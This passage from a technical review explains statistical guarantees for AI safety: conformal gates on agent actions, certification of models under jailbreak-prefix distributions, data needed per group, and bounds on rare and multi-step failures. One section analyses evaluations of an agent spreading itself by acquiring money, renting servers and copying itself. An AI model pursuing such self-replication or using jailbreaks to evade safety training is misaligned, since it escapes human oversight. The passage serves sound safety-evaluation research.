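These gates often do not let a model answer at all. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026), a model answers when its stated confidence is above a threshold and otherwise passes the question on. With the error limit at 20 per cent, the method found a valid threshold for only three combinations of model and task. Qwen2.5-14B could answer 99.8 per cent of the questions in ARC, a set of school science questions, and got 8.1 per cent of those wrong. On TruthfulQA, which asks about common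 misconceptions, it could answer only 43.6 per cent. With the limit at 10 per cent, the method found no valid threshold for any combination. Qwen2.5-14B's error rate on ARC was below that limit, but there were too few calibration data to show this with the required confidence.

### Guarantees on the average

*Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) gives a weaker guarantee that needs less data. It guarantees that the expected loss on the next case, averaged over draws of both the calibration data and that case, is at most α.

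For each candidate threshold, the method adds up the losses on the n calibration cases and the worst possible loss on the next case, then divides by n + 1. It chooses the least cautious threshold for which the result is at most α.

*CORA* (2026) applies this method to an agent that operates a phone. A separate model scores the risk of each action the agent proposes, and the agent carries out only those that score below a threshold. With 999 calibration actions and α at 1 per cent, the threshold can let through at most nine harmful ones, because (9 + 1)/1,000 is 1 per cent. With fewer than 99 calibration actions, even a threshold that lets through no harmful actions fails the rule.

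The limit in *CORA* is calculated over all proposed actions, including those the gate blocks. A 1 per cent limit therefore does not ensure that at most 1 per cent of autonomous actions are harmful, as the paper says it does. If the gate blocks half of the proposals, up to 2 per cent of the actions the agent carries out could be harmful. An overall limit can also hide failures in rare, dangerous parts of an action, so *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) sets separate thresholds for fields such as an email's recipient and its body.

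Individual calibration runs can exceed a limit that applies only to their average. Angelopoulos and colleagues set α at 10 per cent for a model that outlines polyps in medical images, and repeated the calibration on 1,000 random splits of the data. The share of polyp pixels missed averaged 9.87 per cent, with a standard deviation of 1.14 points. If the results were roughly normal, about 45 per cent of the runs exceeded 10 per cent. Part of that spread is noise from measuring each run on only 781 images, but the guarantee permits runs above the limit as long as the average does not exceed it. Under *Learn then Test* or a Seldonian guarantee with δ at 5 per cent, at most 5 per cent of runs could have a true rate above the limit.

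Each kind of guarantee implies a weak version of the other. If loss runs from 0 to 1, a Seldonian guarantee with a limit of 10 per cent and a δ of 5 per cent keeps the average risk over runs to at most 14.5 per cent (0.95 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 1). Conversely, a user who wants at most a 5 per cent chance of a risk above 10 per cent could set α to 0.5 per cent. If more than 5 per cent of runs had a risk above 10 per cent, those runs alone would push the average above 0.5 per cent.

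Conformal risk control also requires that the loss never rise as the threshold gets stricter. The number of harmful actions carried out meets this condition, since a stricter gate can only block more of them. But the share of false claims in an answer can rise under a stricter filter. If an answer contains ten claims, two of them false, and the filter removes five true ones, the false share rises from 20 to 40 per cent. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that for losses like this, the method can miss its target by almost any amount.

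### Conformal Policy Control

Conformal Policy Control, which Prinster and colleagues published in March 2026, deals with that problem for agents whose behaviour is changing. It starts with two policies, each of which gives the probability of each action in each situation. The safe policy, such as the version already in use, has an expected loss of at most α. The optimised policy may perform better but is untested.

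The method combines the safe and optimised policies by limiting how much more likely an action can become than it is under the safe policy. For each action, it takes the smaller of the optimised policy's probability and β times the safe policy's probability, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the safe policy takes a risky action 1 per cent of the time and the optimised policy takes it 20 per cent of the time. With β at 5, the risky action gets 5 per cent and the alternative keeps its 80 per cent, so after rescaling the agent takes the risky action about 5.9 per cent of the time. A very small β gives the safe policy, and a very large one gives the optimised policy.

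The method chooses β by reusing records of what happened under the safe policy. If a new policy would take a recorded action three times as often, that record counts three times as much. The search starts from the safe end and raises β until the weighted average loss, with an allowance for the next case, exceeds α. The agent then draws proposals from one of the two policies and rejects some of them, so that its actions follow the combined probabilities. Changing α doesn't require retraining the model, but rejected proposals use extra computation.

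The guarantee is that

expected loss ≤ α + max(α, B − α) × ε

where B is now the largest possible loss. The number ε measures how much the chosen β changes, in relative terms, when one calibration record replaces another. With α at 0.1, B at 1 and ε at 0.05, the bound is 0.145. The theorem also assumes exact weights, which are too expensive to compute, so the experiments used approximations.

This guarantee differs from a Seldonian one in two ways. First, it limits an average over situations and calibration sets, so some calibration runs can produce a policy that exceeds the limit. Second, it assumes the user already has a policy within the limit. A Seldonian algorithm can start without one, but if it returns NSF, the user may have no acceptable policy. Conformal Policy Control always returns a policy, and falling back on the safe policy is safe if the assumption holds. An agent's developers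 can support that assumption by putting a high-confidence bound on the loss of the version in use.

The experiments so far are small. In the one most like an agent's task, a language model with 14 million parameters proposed sequences in an artificial version of a molecule design problem. Without control, more than 80 per cent of its proposals soon broke the problem's rules. The method kept that rate near the chosen limit, α. When α was above 0.6, the model found slightly better sequences than without control, probably because it wasted fewer attempts. Letting more than 60 per cent of proposals break the rules makes sense when a bad proposal only wastes computation. The experiment doesn't show how much useful behaviour would remain if harmful actions were limited to 1 per cent.

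### Certifying a fixed model

The third approach tests the model without changing it or its outputs. *Lumos* (2025) describes the usual procedure, in which the tester defines a distribution of prompts, draws a random sample from it, and counts the acceptable responses. The Clopper–Pearson method, the exact binomial calculation from the previous section, turns the count into a range that contains the true rate of acceptable responses with a chosen probability, such as 95 per cent.

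Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs*, used this method to check whether a model treats demographic groups differently. They gave the model sets of prompts that differed only in the group mentioned, such as two requests to complete a sentence about a profession, one about a man and one about a woman. A bias detector then compared the answers. Each certificate bounds the probability that the answers are unbiased when a random prefix comes before the prompts. The researchers drew these prefixes from three distributions.

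- Random prefixes are strings of tokens, the word fragments that a model reads, drawn evenly from its vocabulary.
- Mixtures start with a well-known jailbreak, a text written to get around a model's safety training. The sampler inserts instructions from other jailbreaks and occasionally swaps a token for a random one.
- Soft prefixes add random noise to the numbers that represent a jailbreak inside the model. This requires access to the model's internals, so it works only for open models.

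Each certificate is based on 50 sampled prefixes. The table shows the results for gender bias, averaged over 250 sentences. The first two columns give the share of unbiased answers in ordinary tests, and the last two give the certified ranges.

| Model | No prefix | Original jailbreak | Random prefixes | Mixtures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 100% | 41% | 92–100% | 22–42% |
| GPT-3.5 | 99.5% | 50% | 92–100% | 44–67% |
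| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 99% | 74% | 92–100% | 60–83% |
| GPT-4 | 99.8% | 99.9% | 92–100% | 80–96% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.6% | 99.8% | 93–100% | 92–100% |

These models are now old, but the GPT-4 row still shows why it helps to sample from a distribution. GPT-4 gave almost no biased answers after the original jailbreak but noticeably more after variations on it, so a test with only the original text would have made the model look nearly unbiased. Larger models were not consistently less biased, and some of the unbiased results were refusals to answer.

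The ranges that reach 100 per cent mostly reflect the sample size. If all 50 samples are unbiased, the lower bound is about 93 per cent, so no model could have scored higher. To certify a rate of 99 per cent, the tester would need almost 370 samples, all unbiased. Each certificate also has a 5 per cent chance of error, so of 250 certificates, a dozen could be wrong.

A certificate can also establish that a model is bad. *BEAVER* (2025) drew 300 prompts per task and found, with 95 per cent confidence, that at least 42 per cent of the adversarial prompts in its privacy test were risky for each of five models. This works only when the sample contains failures, because otherwise the lower bound on the failure rate is zero, as *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) points out.

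The result depends heavily on who chooses the distribution. GPT-4's lower bound was 92 per cent with random prefixes and 80 per cent with mixtures, and both are valid certificates for the same model. Neither covers an attacker who searches for the most effective prefix instead of drawing one at random. A developer who certifies ten models and releases the one with the best result brings back the problem of multiple attempts, unless the certificates account for all ten.

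| Approach | What is random | What the guarantee bounds | What happens on failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train a model, then test it (HC-RLHF) | The data for training and testing, and the model's sampled answers | The probability of returning a model whose average cost is above the limit | The algorithm returns NSF, and the user decides what to run |
| Set a gate or cap on a finished model | The calibration cases and, for conformal methods, the next case | The probability that the chosen setting is over the limit or, for conformal methods, the expected loss | The system returns no setting, blocks the output or uses the safe policy |
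| Certify a fixed model | The prompts drawn from the stated distribution, and the model's sampled answers | The rate of acceptable answers on that distribution | The certificate reports a low or wide range, and the user decides what to do |

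## How much data a guarantee needs when it must cover every group

A limit on the average rate of harmful answers protects small groups least. If 1 per cent of a model's answers are harmful, the rate could be 10 per cent in a group that receives a tenth of the answers, or 100 per cent in a group that receives a hundredth. To rule this out, a tester has to apply the limit to each group separately, which requires enough data from each group.

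### How the exact bound works

The Clopper–Pearson method shows how much data the guarantee needs. When a tester finds E errors in n cases, the upper bound on the true error rate is the rate at which E or fewer errors would occur with probability δ. In the earlier example, this bound was about 9.6 per cent.

The tester can therefore turn a limit into a maximum number of errors before collecting any data. The bound is at most the limit, α, exactly when

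Pr(a model with error rate α makes E or fewer errors in n cases) ≤ δ

With α at 10 per cent, δ at 5 per cent and 179 cases, the largest E that satisfies this is 11. A model with an error rate of exactly 10 per cent would make about 18 errors on average, and would make 11 or fewer just under 5 per cent of the time.

In *Available Guardrails*, Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026) use the same rule to calculate how often a good system would pass. Their figures count only the outputs that a gate lets through. A system with a true error rate of 5 per cent, half the permitted rate, makes about nine errors in 179 cases. It makes 11 or fewer, the most allowed, about 81 per cent of the time, so it fails to be certified in about one test in five.

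### Confidence, groups and the margin

When a tester certifies several groups at once, the permitted failure probabilities add up, as they do for separate constraints, so Priye and colleagues divide δ equally among the groups. The table gives the number of cases each group needs for an 80 per cent chance of a certificate, with a 10 per cent error limit and a total δ of 5 per cent. The last column assumes that the groups don't overlap.

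| Groups | δ for each group | True error rate | Cases per group | Cases in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 179 | 179 |
| 5 | 1% | 5% | 287 | 1,435 |
| 50 | 0.1% | 5% | 450 | 22,500 |
| 500 | 0.01% | 5% | 600 | 300,000 |
| 50 | 0.1% | 9% | 13,407 | 670,350 |

The number of cases needed per group rises slowly as groups are added. Going from fifty groups to five hundred adds 150 cases per group, although the total rises more than thirteenfold because there are ten times as many groups. In the same rows, a single group tested at a δ of 0.1 per cent also needs 450 cases, so making the test fifty times stricter takes about two and a half times the data.

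The margin between the true error rate and the limit matters far more. A standard approximation shows why. If r is the true error rate, the number of cases needed is roughly

n ≈ ((z₁√(α(1 − α)) + z₂√(r(1 − r))) / (α − r))²

z₁ depends on the δ for each group, and z₂ depends on the chance of passing that the tester wants. With fifty groups, z₁ is about 3.09 and z₂ is about 0.84. The margin, α − r, is squared in the denominator, so a margin one-fifth as wide needs about 25 times as much data. The exact increase in the table, from 450 to 13,407, is about thirtyfold, partly because an error rate of 9 per cent produces noisier counts than one of 5 per cent.

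An earlier fairness tool also needs little extra data for high confidence, but much more when a classifier is close to the limit. *Probabilistic Verification of Fairness Properties via Concentration* (Bastani, Zhang and Solar-Lezama, 2019) describes a tool that tests a classifier on simulated people, drawing more of them until it can decide whether the classifier meets a limit such as the 80 per cent rule. Because a program generates the people, the supply of data is limited only by computing time. With a permitted error chance of one in ten billion, the tool checked a neural network with about 16 million parameters in under 12 minutes. But if the ratio of the two groups' selection rates is exactly 80 per cent, the tool may run forever, because no sample is large enough to settle whether the classifier meets the limit.

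The 80 per cent chance applies to each group separately, so with fifty groups, about ten will fail to get a certificate even if all fifty are well within the limit. For an 80 per cent chance that all fifty get one, each group would need roughly 900 cases instead of 450, if the results are independent.

Small groups are also hard to sample. If a group makes up one case in a thousand, a tester who draws cases at random needs about 450,000 cases to find 450 from that group. Sampling each group directly avoids this, but only if the tester can identify its members in advance. More data on the majority does not help much, even when the constraint limits the gap between two groups. If both groups have a selection rate of 50 per cent and the smaller has 100 people in the sample, the standard error of the gap is at least 5 percentage points, however large the other group is.

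### Merging groups to save data

Merging small groups and certifying each merged group as a whole is one way to save data. Priye and colleagues tried to choose the mergers that would let the most traffic through certified gates. Their baseline gave each merged group a similar amount of data.

In simulations where the planner was given every group's true error rate and share of traffic, it raised the share of traffic certified by an average of 15.7 percentage points over the baseline. When it estimated these values from a sample, the average gain fell to 0.5 points, and with 500 original groups it certified 6.6 points less than the baseline. The planner tended to pick groupings that looked good in the sample by chance, much as a search over many models can pick an unsafe one that happens to test well.

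The researchers recovered part of the gain with a planner that built eight candidate groupings on one part of the planning data and chose among them using another part. In a separate set of simulations, this planner beat the baseline by 6 points on average, though it did worse than the baseline in 221 of 1,340 configurations. Its average lead over random groupings was only 2.1 points, and its median lead was zero. Most of the benefit came from choosing on fresh data, since a planner that chose among five random groupings did nearly as well. A bad plan, like a poor search for a candidate model, reduces the number of certificates issued but doesn't invalidate those that are.

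Merging also changes what a certificate means, because a certificate for "Welsh and Portuguese" does not show that the system works in Welsh. In an experiment on sorting requests to a voice assistant, the researchers allowed mergers only within 18 everyday scenarios, so that each merged group still meant something to a user. This cut certified traffic by 17 to 25 points. Under this restriction, the planner that chose on fresh data did worse than the simpler one in all twenty comparisons. With either planner, fewer than six of the 18 scenarios on average had any certified gate.

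A tester who has to keep the groups separate can still divide δ unevenly, giving more to the groups that are close to passing. The guarantee holds if the tester fixes the shares before seeing the test data and the shares add up to no more than δ. In simulations, uneven division raised certified traffic by 3.8 points with known error rates and 1.1 points with estimated ones.

### Unfairness in the overlaps

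Separate tests for a few named groups can miss unfairness where those groups overlap, as in the earlier example of gender and skin tone. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* describes an extreme case in which a classifier accepts every black man and every white woman and rejects everyone else. If the population is split evenly by race and sex, the classifier accepts half of each named group but no black women.

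Ordinary fairness methods produce milder versions of this. According to the review *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), several common methods in later experiments often met their limits for single attributes but violated them for combinations of attributes.

Twenty yes-or-no attributes define about a million groups. The data needed to test them all grows with the number of attributes rather than the number of groups. This is much less data than the table above would suggest, for two reasons. Each person belongs to many overlapping groups, so one record serves many tests. The definition of fairness also multiplies each group's gap by the group's share of the population, which reduces the data needed but protects small groups only weakly. If the limit on that product is 0.01, a group that makes up a tenth of the population can have a selection rate 10 points from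 the average, and a group that makes up 1 per cent can have any rate at all.

Finding the worst-treated group is also hard computationally, and under standard assumptions in computer science, no efficient algorithm can do it in every case. An auditor has to look for a simple rule that predicts the classifier's decisions from people's protected attributes, because the people such a rule picks out are treated differently. Ordinary learning methods often work in practice, and the researchers used them to audit and train classifiers on a crime dataset with 18 protected attributes.

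### What multicalibration offers

Scores that are calibrated within a group can also be unfair. If 40 per cent of a group would repay a loan, a bank can give everyone in it a score of 40 per cent. That score is calibrated, but it is unfair to the people who would certainly repay. In *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) proposed multicalibration, which requires scores to be approximately calibrated for every group in a chosen family. The family might contain every group that a combination of four attributes can describe. If one of those combinations identifies the reliable borrowers, the bank can no longer give them all a score of 40 per cent.

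A typical algorithm starts with any predictor and looks for a group whose members with a given score have an average outcome that differs from that score. It changes those predictions to the observed average, then repeats until no large difference remains. Each correction reduces the squared error, so this kind of fairness need not make predictions less accurate.

Guaranteeing calibration for every group takes more data than ordinary calibration. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves that the number of examples needed to bring the error down to ε grows roughly as 1/ε³ when the number of groups can grow as ε shrinks, compared with about 1/ε² for ordinary calibration. Halving the error therefore takes about eight times the data instead of four. The number of groups adds only a logarithmic factor. As with fairness gerrymandering, the error measure gives small groups less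 weight.

Multicalibration makes predicted probabilities closely match actual frequencies within each group, but it doesn't limit harm. Suppose a language model gives false answers to 30 per cent of medical questions. A predictor that assigns each medical answer a 30 per cent chance of being false is calibrated on medicine, but the answers are no better, and someone still has to decide how to act on the prediction.

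### No guarantee for every individual

Making the groups smaller eventually leads to a guarantee for each person. Statisticians have studied such individual guarantees for prediction intervals, which are ranges that should contain the true outcome with a stated probability, called the coverage. A doctor might tell a patient that a drug will lower their blood pressure by 10 to 15 points, with 95 per cent coverage. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) point out in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* that such a statement could be wrong for every patient under 25 and still be right for 95 per cent of patients overall.

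Earlier results by Vovk and by Lei and Wasserman rule out a useful guarantee for every individual without assumptions about the population. If patients' features, such as age and weight, vary continuously, any method that promises 95 per cent coverage at each exact combination must give intervals of infinite average length. This is because the data almost never contain two patients with the same combination, and without assumptions, the results of similar patients prove nothing about any given patient.

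Barber and colleagues extended this to groups, asking for 95 per cent coverage in every possible group that contains at least a tenth of the population. A crude method is to require 99.5 per cent coverage overall, because even if every miss fell in the same tenth, that group would still have 95 per cent coverage. They proved that no method can do substantially better, and the resulting intervals are usually far too wide to be useful.

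The result depends on allowing every possible group. If the tester lists the groups in advance, or restricts them to a simple family such as groups of patients similar to a given patient, the tester can get useful intervals with enough data. The tester can also assume that similar patients have similar outcomes, but the guarantee then depends on that assumption.

### Groups of prompts

For a language model, the groups might be languages, topics or the tools an agent uses. Several recent methods give guarantees for such groups, but most of them do so by making the model answer less.

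Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, set separate confidence thresholds for easy, medium and hard questions, using Clopper–Pearson bounds and dividing δ among the groups. On school science questions with a 10 per cent error limit, Qwen3-4B answered 48 per cent of questions with separate thresholds, compared with 85 per cent with a single threshold. With separate thresholds, its measured error rate never exceeded the limit in 500 trials. With a single threshold, the error rate exceeded the limit in 11 per cent of ordinary trials and in up to 47 per cent when the mix of groups changed. On a harder benchmark, MMLU-Pro, Qwen3-4B declined every question under the groupwise method.

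The 11 per cent is surprising because δ was 5 per cent. Salem and colleagues attribute it to the small calibration set, but the exact bound is valid at any sample size. Two likely causes are noise in the test results and the way they chose the threshold. They took the loosest passing threshold out of 100 candidates instead of stopping at the first failure. Their groupwise method chooses thresholds in the same way, so its trial results support it better than its theorem does.

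*Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (Noh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that removes claims from an answer, using a separate threshold for each group, such as each type of medical question. Within each group, the probability that every remaining claim is true is at least 1 − α. This is the weaker, conformal kind of guarantee, which averages over calibration sets. Small groups get stricter thresholds, so the filter removes more true claims from their answers.

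Priye and colleagues tested a gate on an agent's tool calls, using 753 records from Qwen2.5-14B, which made the right call 83 per cent of the time. When they required at least 80 per cent of the accepted calls to be correct, one gate for all tools let 79 per cent of calls through. Certifying four categories of tool separately reduced this to 41 per cent. When they raised the requirement to 90 per cent, the single gate let 17 per cent through and separate certification let 9 per cent through. But in their film recommendation experiment, going from one group to two raised the share let through from 65 to 79 per cent under the 80 per cent requirement, because each group could have a threshold that suited it.

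All of these methods need a list of groups. Anti-discrimination law gives fairness researchers a starting point, such as race, sex and religion, but there is no agreed list for prompts. The list could also be very long, since twenty languages, thirty topics and ten tools combine into 6,000 groups. Under the assumptions of the table's 5 per cent rows, each group would need roughly 770 cases, or about 4.6 million in total, and someone would have to judge whether each answer was acceptable.

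The groups that matter may not be visible in the prompt. Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, took a predictor of whether Qwen3-8B's answers were correct and multicalibrated it across topics. For one set of computer security answers, its average confidence was 76 per cent and 75 per cent of the answers were correct, so a test by topic alone would have found nothing wrong. But when the model's written reasoning had considered several plausible answers, only 50 per cent were correct, compared with 91 per cent of the rest. Adding groups based on the reasoning reduced the predictor's squared error by 4.5 to 15 per cent across four benchmarks.

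Language models are easier to test than patients in one way, because a tester can give a model the same prompt thousands of times. If the model samples its answers at random, the Clopper–Pearson method then bounds the failure rate on that exact prompt. The impossibility results still apply to untested prompts, including those that differ from a tested prompt by one word.

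## Rare failures and tasks of many steps

The number of tests needed also depends on how rare failures must be. Fairness limits usually allow a few per cent, such as a 5-point gap in approval rates, because the harm comes from a pattern across many decisions. With a capable agent, a single failure may be too many, for example if it deletes a hospital's records or helps someone make a weapon. A useful limit on such failures might be one in a million, and showing that a model meets it takes about 50,000 times as many tests as showing that it meets a limit of 5 per cent.

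### The zero-failure rule

Suppose a model passes all of n independent tests. If its true failure rate is p, the probability of such a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper bound at 95 per cent confidence is the rate at which this probability falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

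This is the Clopper–Pearson bound for a test with no failures. Drug safety specialists call it the rule of three, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes its use when nobody in a trial has had a particular side effect. If 3,000 patients took the drug and none had the side effect, the true risk could still be one in 1,000.

| Limit on the failure rate | Tests if none may fail | Tests if one may fail |
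|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,700 |
| One in a million | about 3 million | about 4.7 million |

The tester has to choose a column in advance, because running more tests after seeing a failure counts as a retry.

To be likely to pass, the model also has to fail much less often than the limit allows. A model that fails once in two million cases has only about a 22 per cent chance of getting through three million tests without a failure, while one that fails once in ten million has about a 74 per cent chance.

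Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applied the rule to eight public safety benchmarks. A clean result on AdvBench, which has 520 prompts, gives an upper bound of 0.57 per cent on the failure rate. A clean result on the largest benchmark, which has 2,100 questions, gives a bound of 0.14 per cent. A model that produces a harmful answer once in 1,000 prompts would get a clean result on AdvBench 59 per cent of the time. Benchmarks of this size can rule out common kinds of harm but not rare ones.

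Even these bounds are optimistic, because benchmarks often contain many prompts written from one template, and a model tends to respond similarly to similar prompts. A standard correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. AdvBench's 520 prompts would then provide about as much information as 153 independent ones, and the bound would rise to roughly 2 per cent.

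Repeated answers to one prompt cause a similar problem. Kaur's example is Anthropic's report on Claude 2, an early model. Anthropic drew five answers to each of 328 prompts and reported that four prompts had led to at least one harmful answer. This supports a range of 0.33 to 3.09 per cent for the share of such prompts, but the share of harmful answers, which matters more to users, can't be calculated from it.

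Whether a failure rate is low enough depends on how much people use the model. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) calculates the expected number of failures by multiplying the number of queries by the failure rate. A service that answers ten million queries a day and fails on one in a million would fail about ten times a day. The paper repeats the calculation for three definitions of failure. The broadest includes gibberish, which made up 6 per cent of one model's answers and almost none of another's.

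### Average harm and rare disasters

A limit on average harm can allow rare disasters. A company might let an agent make payments and limit the average loss to £1 per task. An agent that loses 50p on every task meets this limit, but so does one that loses £500,000 on one task in a million and nothing on the rest, because it also loses 50p on average. Only the second could bankrupt a small company. HC-RLHF limits expected cost, so it also allows rare disasters.

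If the rare loss were £5 million, the second agent's average loss would be £5, well over the limit. But there is a 99.6 per cent chance that the loss wouldn't occur in 4,000 random test tasks, and the t-test would then give an upper bound of zero and pass the agent. Hoeffding's inequality would avoid this mistake, but with losses of up to £5 million, reducing its margin to £1 would take about 37 trillion tests.

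The company could instead limit the share of tasks that lose more than £10,000. The zero-failure rule then applies, and a limit of one in a million requires about three million tests with no loss above that amount. Smaller losses could still add up, so the company may want to limit the average loss as well. Neither limit rules out a £5 million loss on some future task.

### Small risks over many steps

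An agent's task may involve many hundreds of actions, and agents are likely to take on longer tasks as models improve. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that public models are rapidly getting better at skills relevant to AI research and development. If an agent has a 0.1 per cent chance of failure at each of 1,000 independent steps, the chance of at least one failure is

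1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

or about 63 per cent. To reduce this to 1 per cent, the developer would have to cut the failure rate per step to about one in 100,000, and a tester would need about 300,000 clean steps to show it. The tester could instead run the whole task 299 times without a failure. That also takes about 300,000 steps, but it doesn't require the steps to be independent.

Steps in a real task often depend on each other. An agent that misreads its instructions at the start may get everything after that wrong. If each task has 1,000 steps, a failure rate of 0.1 per cent per step means an average of one failure per task. The failures could all occur in one task out of 1,000, which goes wrong at every step, so only 0.1 per cent of tasks would contain a failure. Or each task could contain exactly one failure, at a random step, so every task would contain one. The average rate per step is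 therefore a very poor guide to how many tasks will go wrong.

A stricter condition gives a better bound. If the chance of failure at the next step never exceeds 0.1 per cent, whatever has happened so far, the chance of at least one failure in 1,000 steps is at most 63 per cent. Testers can't confirm this condition from the average failure rate over all steps, because the average may include situations in which failure is much more likely.

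### What ten failed attempts at each milestone prove

Some dangerous tasks cause harm only if the agent completes every stage. To spread on its own, for example, an agent might have to acquire money, rent a server and install a copy of itself. Evaluators divide such a task into milestones and run the agent several times from a prepared state before each one. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) shows what evaluators can prove if the agent fails every run.

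An agent's chance of completing a task of many steps depends on what it loses when an attempt fails. Suppose the task has k milestones, each attempt at a milestone has a small chance p of success, and the agent makes B attempts in total. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, its chance of completing the task is roughly B × pᵏ. If it keeps its progress, the chance is roughly (B × p)ᵏ / k!. With p at 0.1 per cent, four milestones and 100 attempts, that is about one in ten billion with resets and four in a million without them.

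Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues applied their method to a published evaluation in which two Gemini 1.0 models each failed ten times at all four milestones of a task. They calculated, at 97.5 per cent confidence, how many attempts a model could make before its chance of completing the task might exceed 1 per cent.

1. Ten failures at one milestone rule out only success rates above 31 per cent. Forty failures across four milestones rule out much more, because the rates cannot all be high.
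2. The worst case is the set of success rates with the largest product that would still produce forty failures at least 2.5 per cent of the time. Each rate is then about 8.8 per cent, and the product is about 0.00006.
3. With resets, the agent needs four successes in a row. Such a run can end at B − 3 different points, so the chance of completion is at most (B − 3) × 0.00006. This stays within 1 per cent for up to 169 attempts.
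4. If the agent keeps its progress, any four successes will do. In the worst case, the chance of getting them is about 0.8 per cent with ten attempts and just over 1 per cent with eleven.

With the same forty failures, we can therefore certify 169 attempts in one case and only 10 in the other. A computer-assisted proof raises the 169 to 185.

The difference grows with the number of attempts. To limit the completion risk to one in 10,000 over a million attempts, an evaluator would need about 1,200 failed test runs if the agent's progress resets after each attempt, and about 16 million if the agent keeps its progress. Agents can often save files and notes, so the larger figure may be more accurate for many tasks.

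### The untested assumption

The certificate also assumes that at every milestone, after any history of earlier attempts, the agent's chance of success in deployment is no higher than its chance from the prepared test state. The evaluation doesn't check this. It could be false if the agent learns from its mistakes, or if it reaches a milestone with useful information that the prepared state left out. The certificate also assumes that the agent can't skip a milestone.

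Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues use a hidden variable to show that keeping the average success rate the same in deployment isn't enough. An agent might face a task with two milestones, in which it keeps its progress and has two attempts. In 1 per cent of cases, a hidden condition, such as a badly secured server, makes every attempt succeed, and in the rest every attempt fails.

An evaluator who tests each milestone from a fresh start will measure a 1 per cent success rate at both. Multiplying the two rates gives a completion risk of one in 10,000, but the true risk is one in 100, because an agent that has passed the first milestone is certain to pass the second. The error grows with the number of milestones. With four milestones and a measured rate of 8.8 per cent at each, a hidden condition of this kind would make the true risk over four attempts 8.8 per cent instead of 0.006 per cent.

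An evaluator can avoid this problem by testing the whole series of attempts. The same 1 per cent limit at 97.5 per cent confidence would then require 368 series in which the agent never completes the task. At 169 attempts each, that could take about 62,000 attempts instead of 40. The evaluation with 40 attempts is smaller almost entirely because it relies on an assumption that it doesn't test.

### Predicting the first unsafe answer

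Evaluators can also try to learn more from each test. In one of Kaur's examples, a series of attacks has a 90 per cent chance of succeeding if the model is unsafe and a 10 per cent chance if it is safe. If the attacks fail, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. With a fixed benchmark, evaluators would need about 4,400 prompts without a single harmful response to shift the odds as much between harm rates of 0.1 and 0.05 per cent. But the factor of nine is an estimate, because it depends on knowing both of the attacks' success rates. To measure the rate for unsafe models, evaluators need a model they already know to be unsafe.

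In *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2026) predict how many answers a model can give to a prompt before one is unsafe. They use methods from survival analysis, which medical researchers use to estimate how long patients will live when some are still alive at the end of a study. Similarly, many prompts have produced no unsafe answer when the testing budget runs out.

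1. The researchers draw 500 answers to each training prompt and train a predictor of when the first unsafe one will appear.
2. They take a separate set of calibration prompts and decide at random which to test, before seeing any answers. Prompts that need many answers are less likely to be chosen, and those that are chosen count for more to make up for it.
3. They choose the highest setting of the predictor for which at most about 10 per cent of prompts, after weighting, produce an unsafe answer earlier than predicted.

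The predictor can then give a lower bound for a new prompt without sampling any answers to it. In the main experiment, the researchers used 99,442 prompts and about 30 million answers from Llama 3.2 1B, a small model, and a classifier labelled the toxic answers. The bounds held for close to 90 per cent of test prompts at every budget. A simpler way of dividing the budget gave unreliable bounds when the budget was small.

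The method's proved guarantee covers less than 90 per cent of prompts. With about 20,000 calibration prompts and 95 per cent confidence, it falls about 3 percentage points short of 90 if the researchers test every prompt fully, and about 18 points short if some prompts count ten times. The guarantee still holds if answers to the same prompt depend on each other, as when a user keeps rewording a request, but the prompts must be drawn independently from the population the model will serve.

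The guarantee covers an average over prompts, so the bound for any particular prompt is only an estimate. Davidov and colleagues warn that a user can't pick out the prompts with the highest bounds and expect 90 per cent of those bounds to hold. The experiment also capped the bounds below 2,400 answers. If a prompt led to an unsafe answer once in a million independent tries, the correct 90 per cent bound would be about 105,000 answers, so the experiment gives no evidence about failures that rare.

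### Adding up the harmful answers

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* describes a way to find very rare failures on a single prompt. A language model writes one token at a time and gives each possible next token a probability. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens in a complete answer gives the exact probability of that answer. The method searches the tree of possible answers for harmful ones and adds up their probabilities. The total can't exceed the true probability of harm, because it counts only the harmful answers that the search has found.

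The search uses two shortcuts. First, once the beginning of an answer is harmful, every continuation counts as harmful, so the search can add the probability of the whole branch and move on. Second, to decide where to look, it compares the model's internal activity on 64 harmful and 64 harmless answers and favours branches that resemble the harmful ones. If this heuristic works badly, the bound will be low but still correct.

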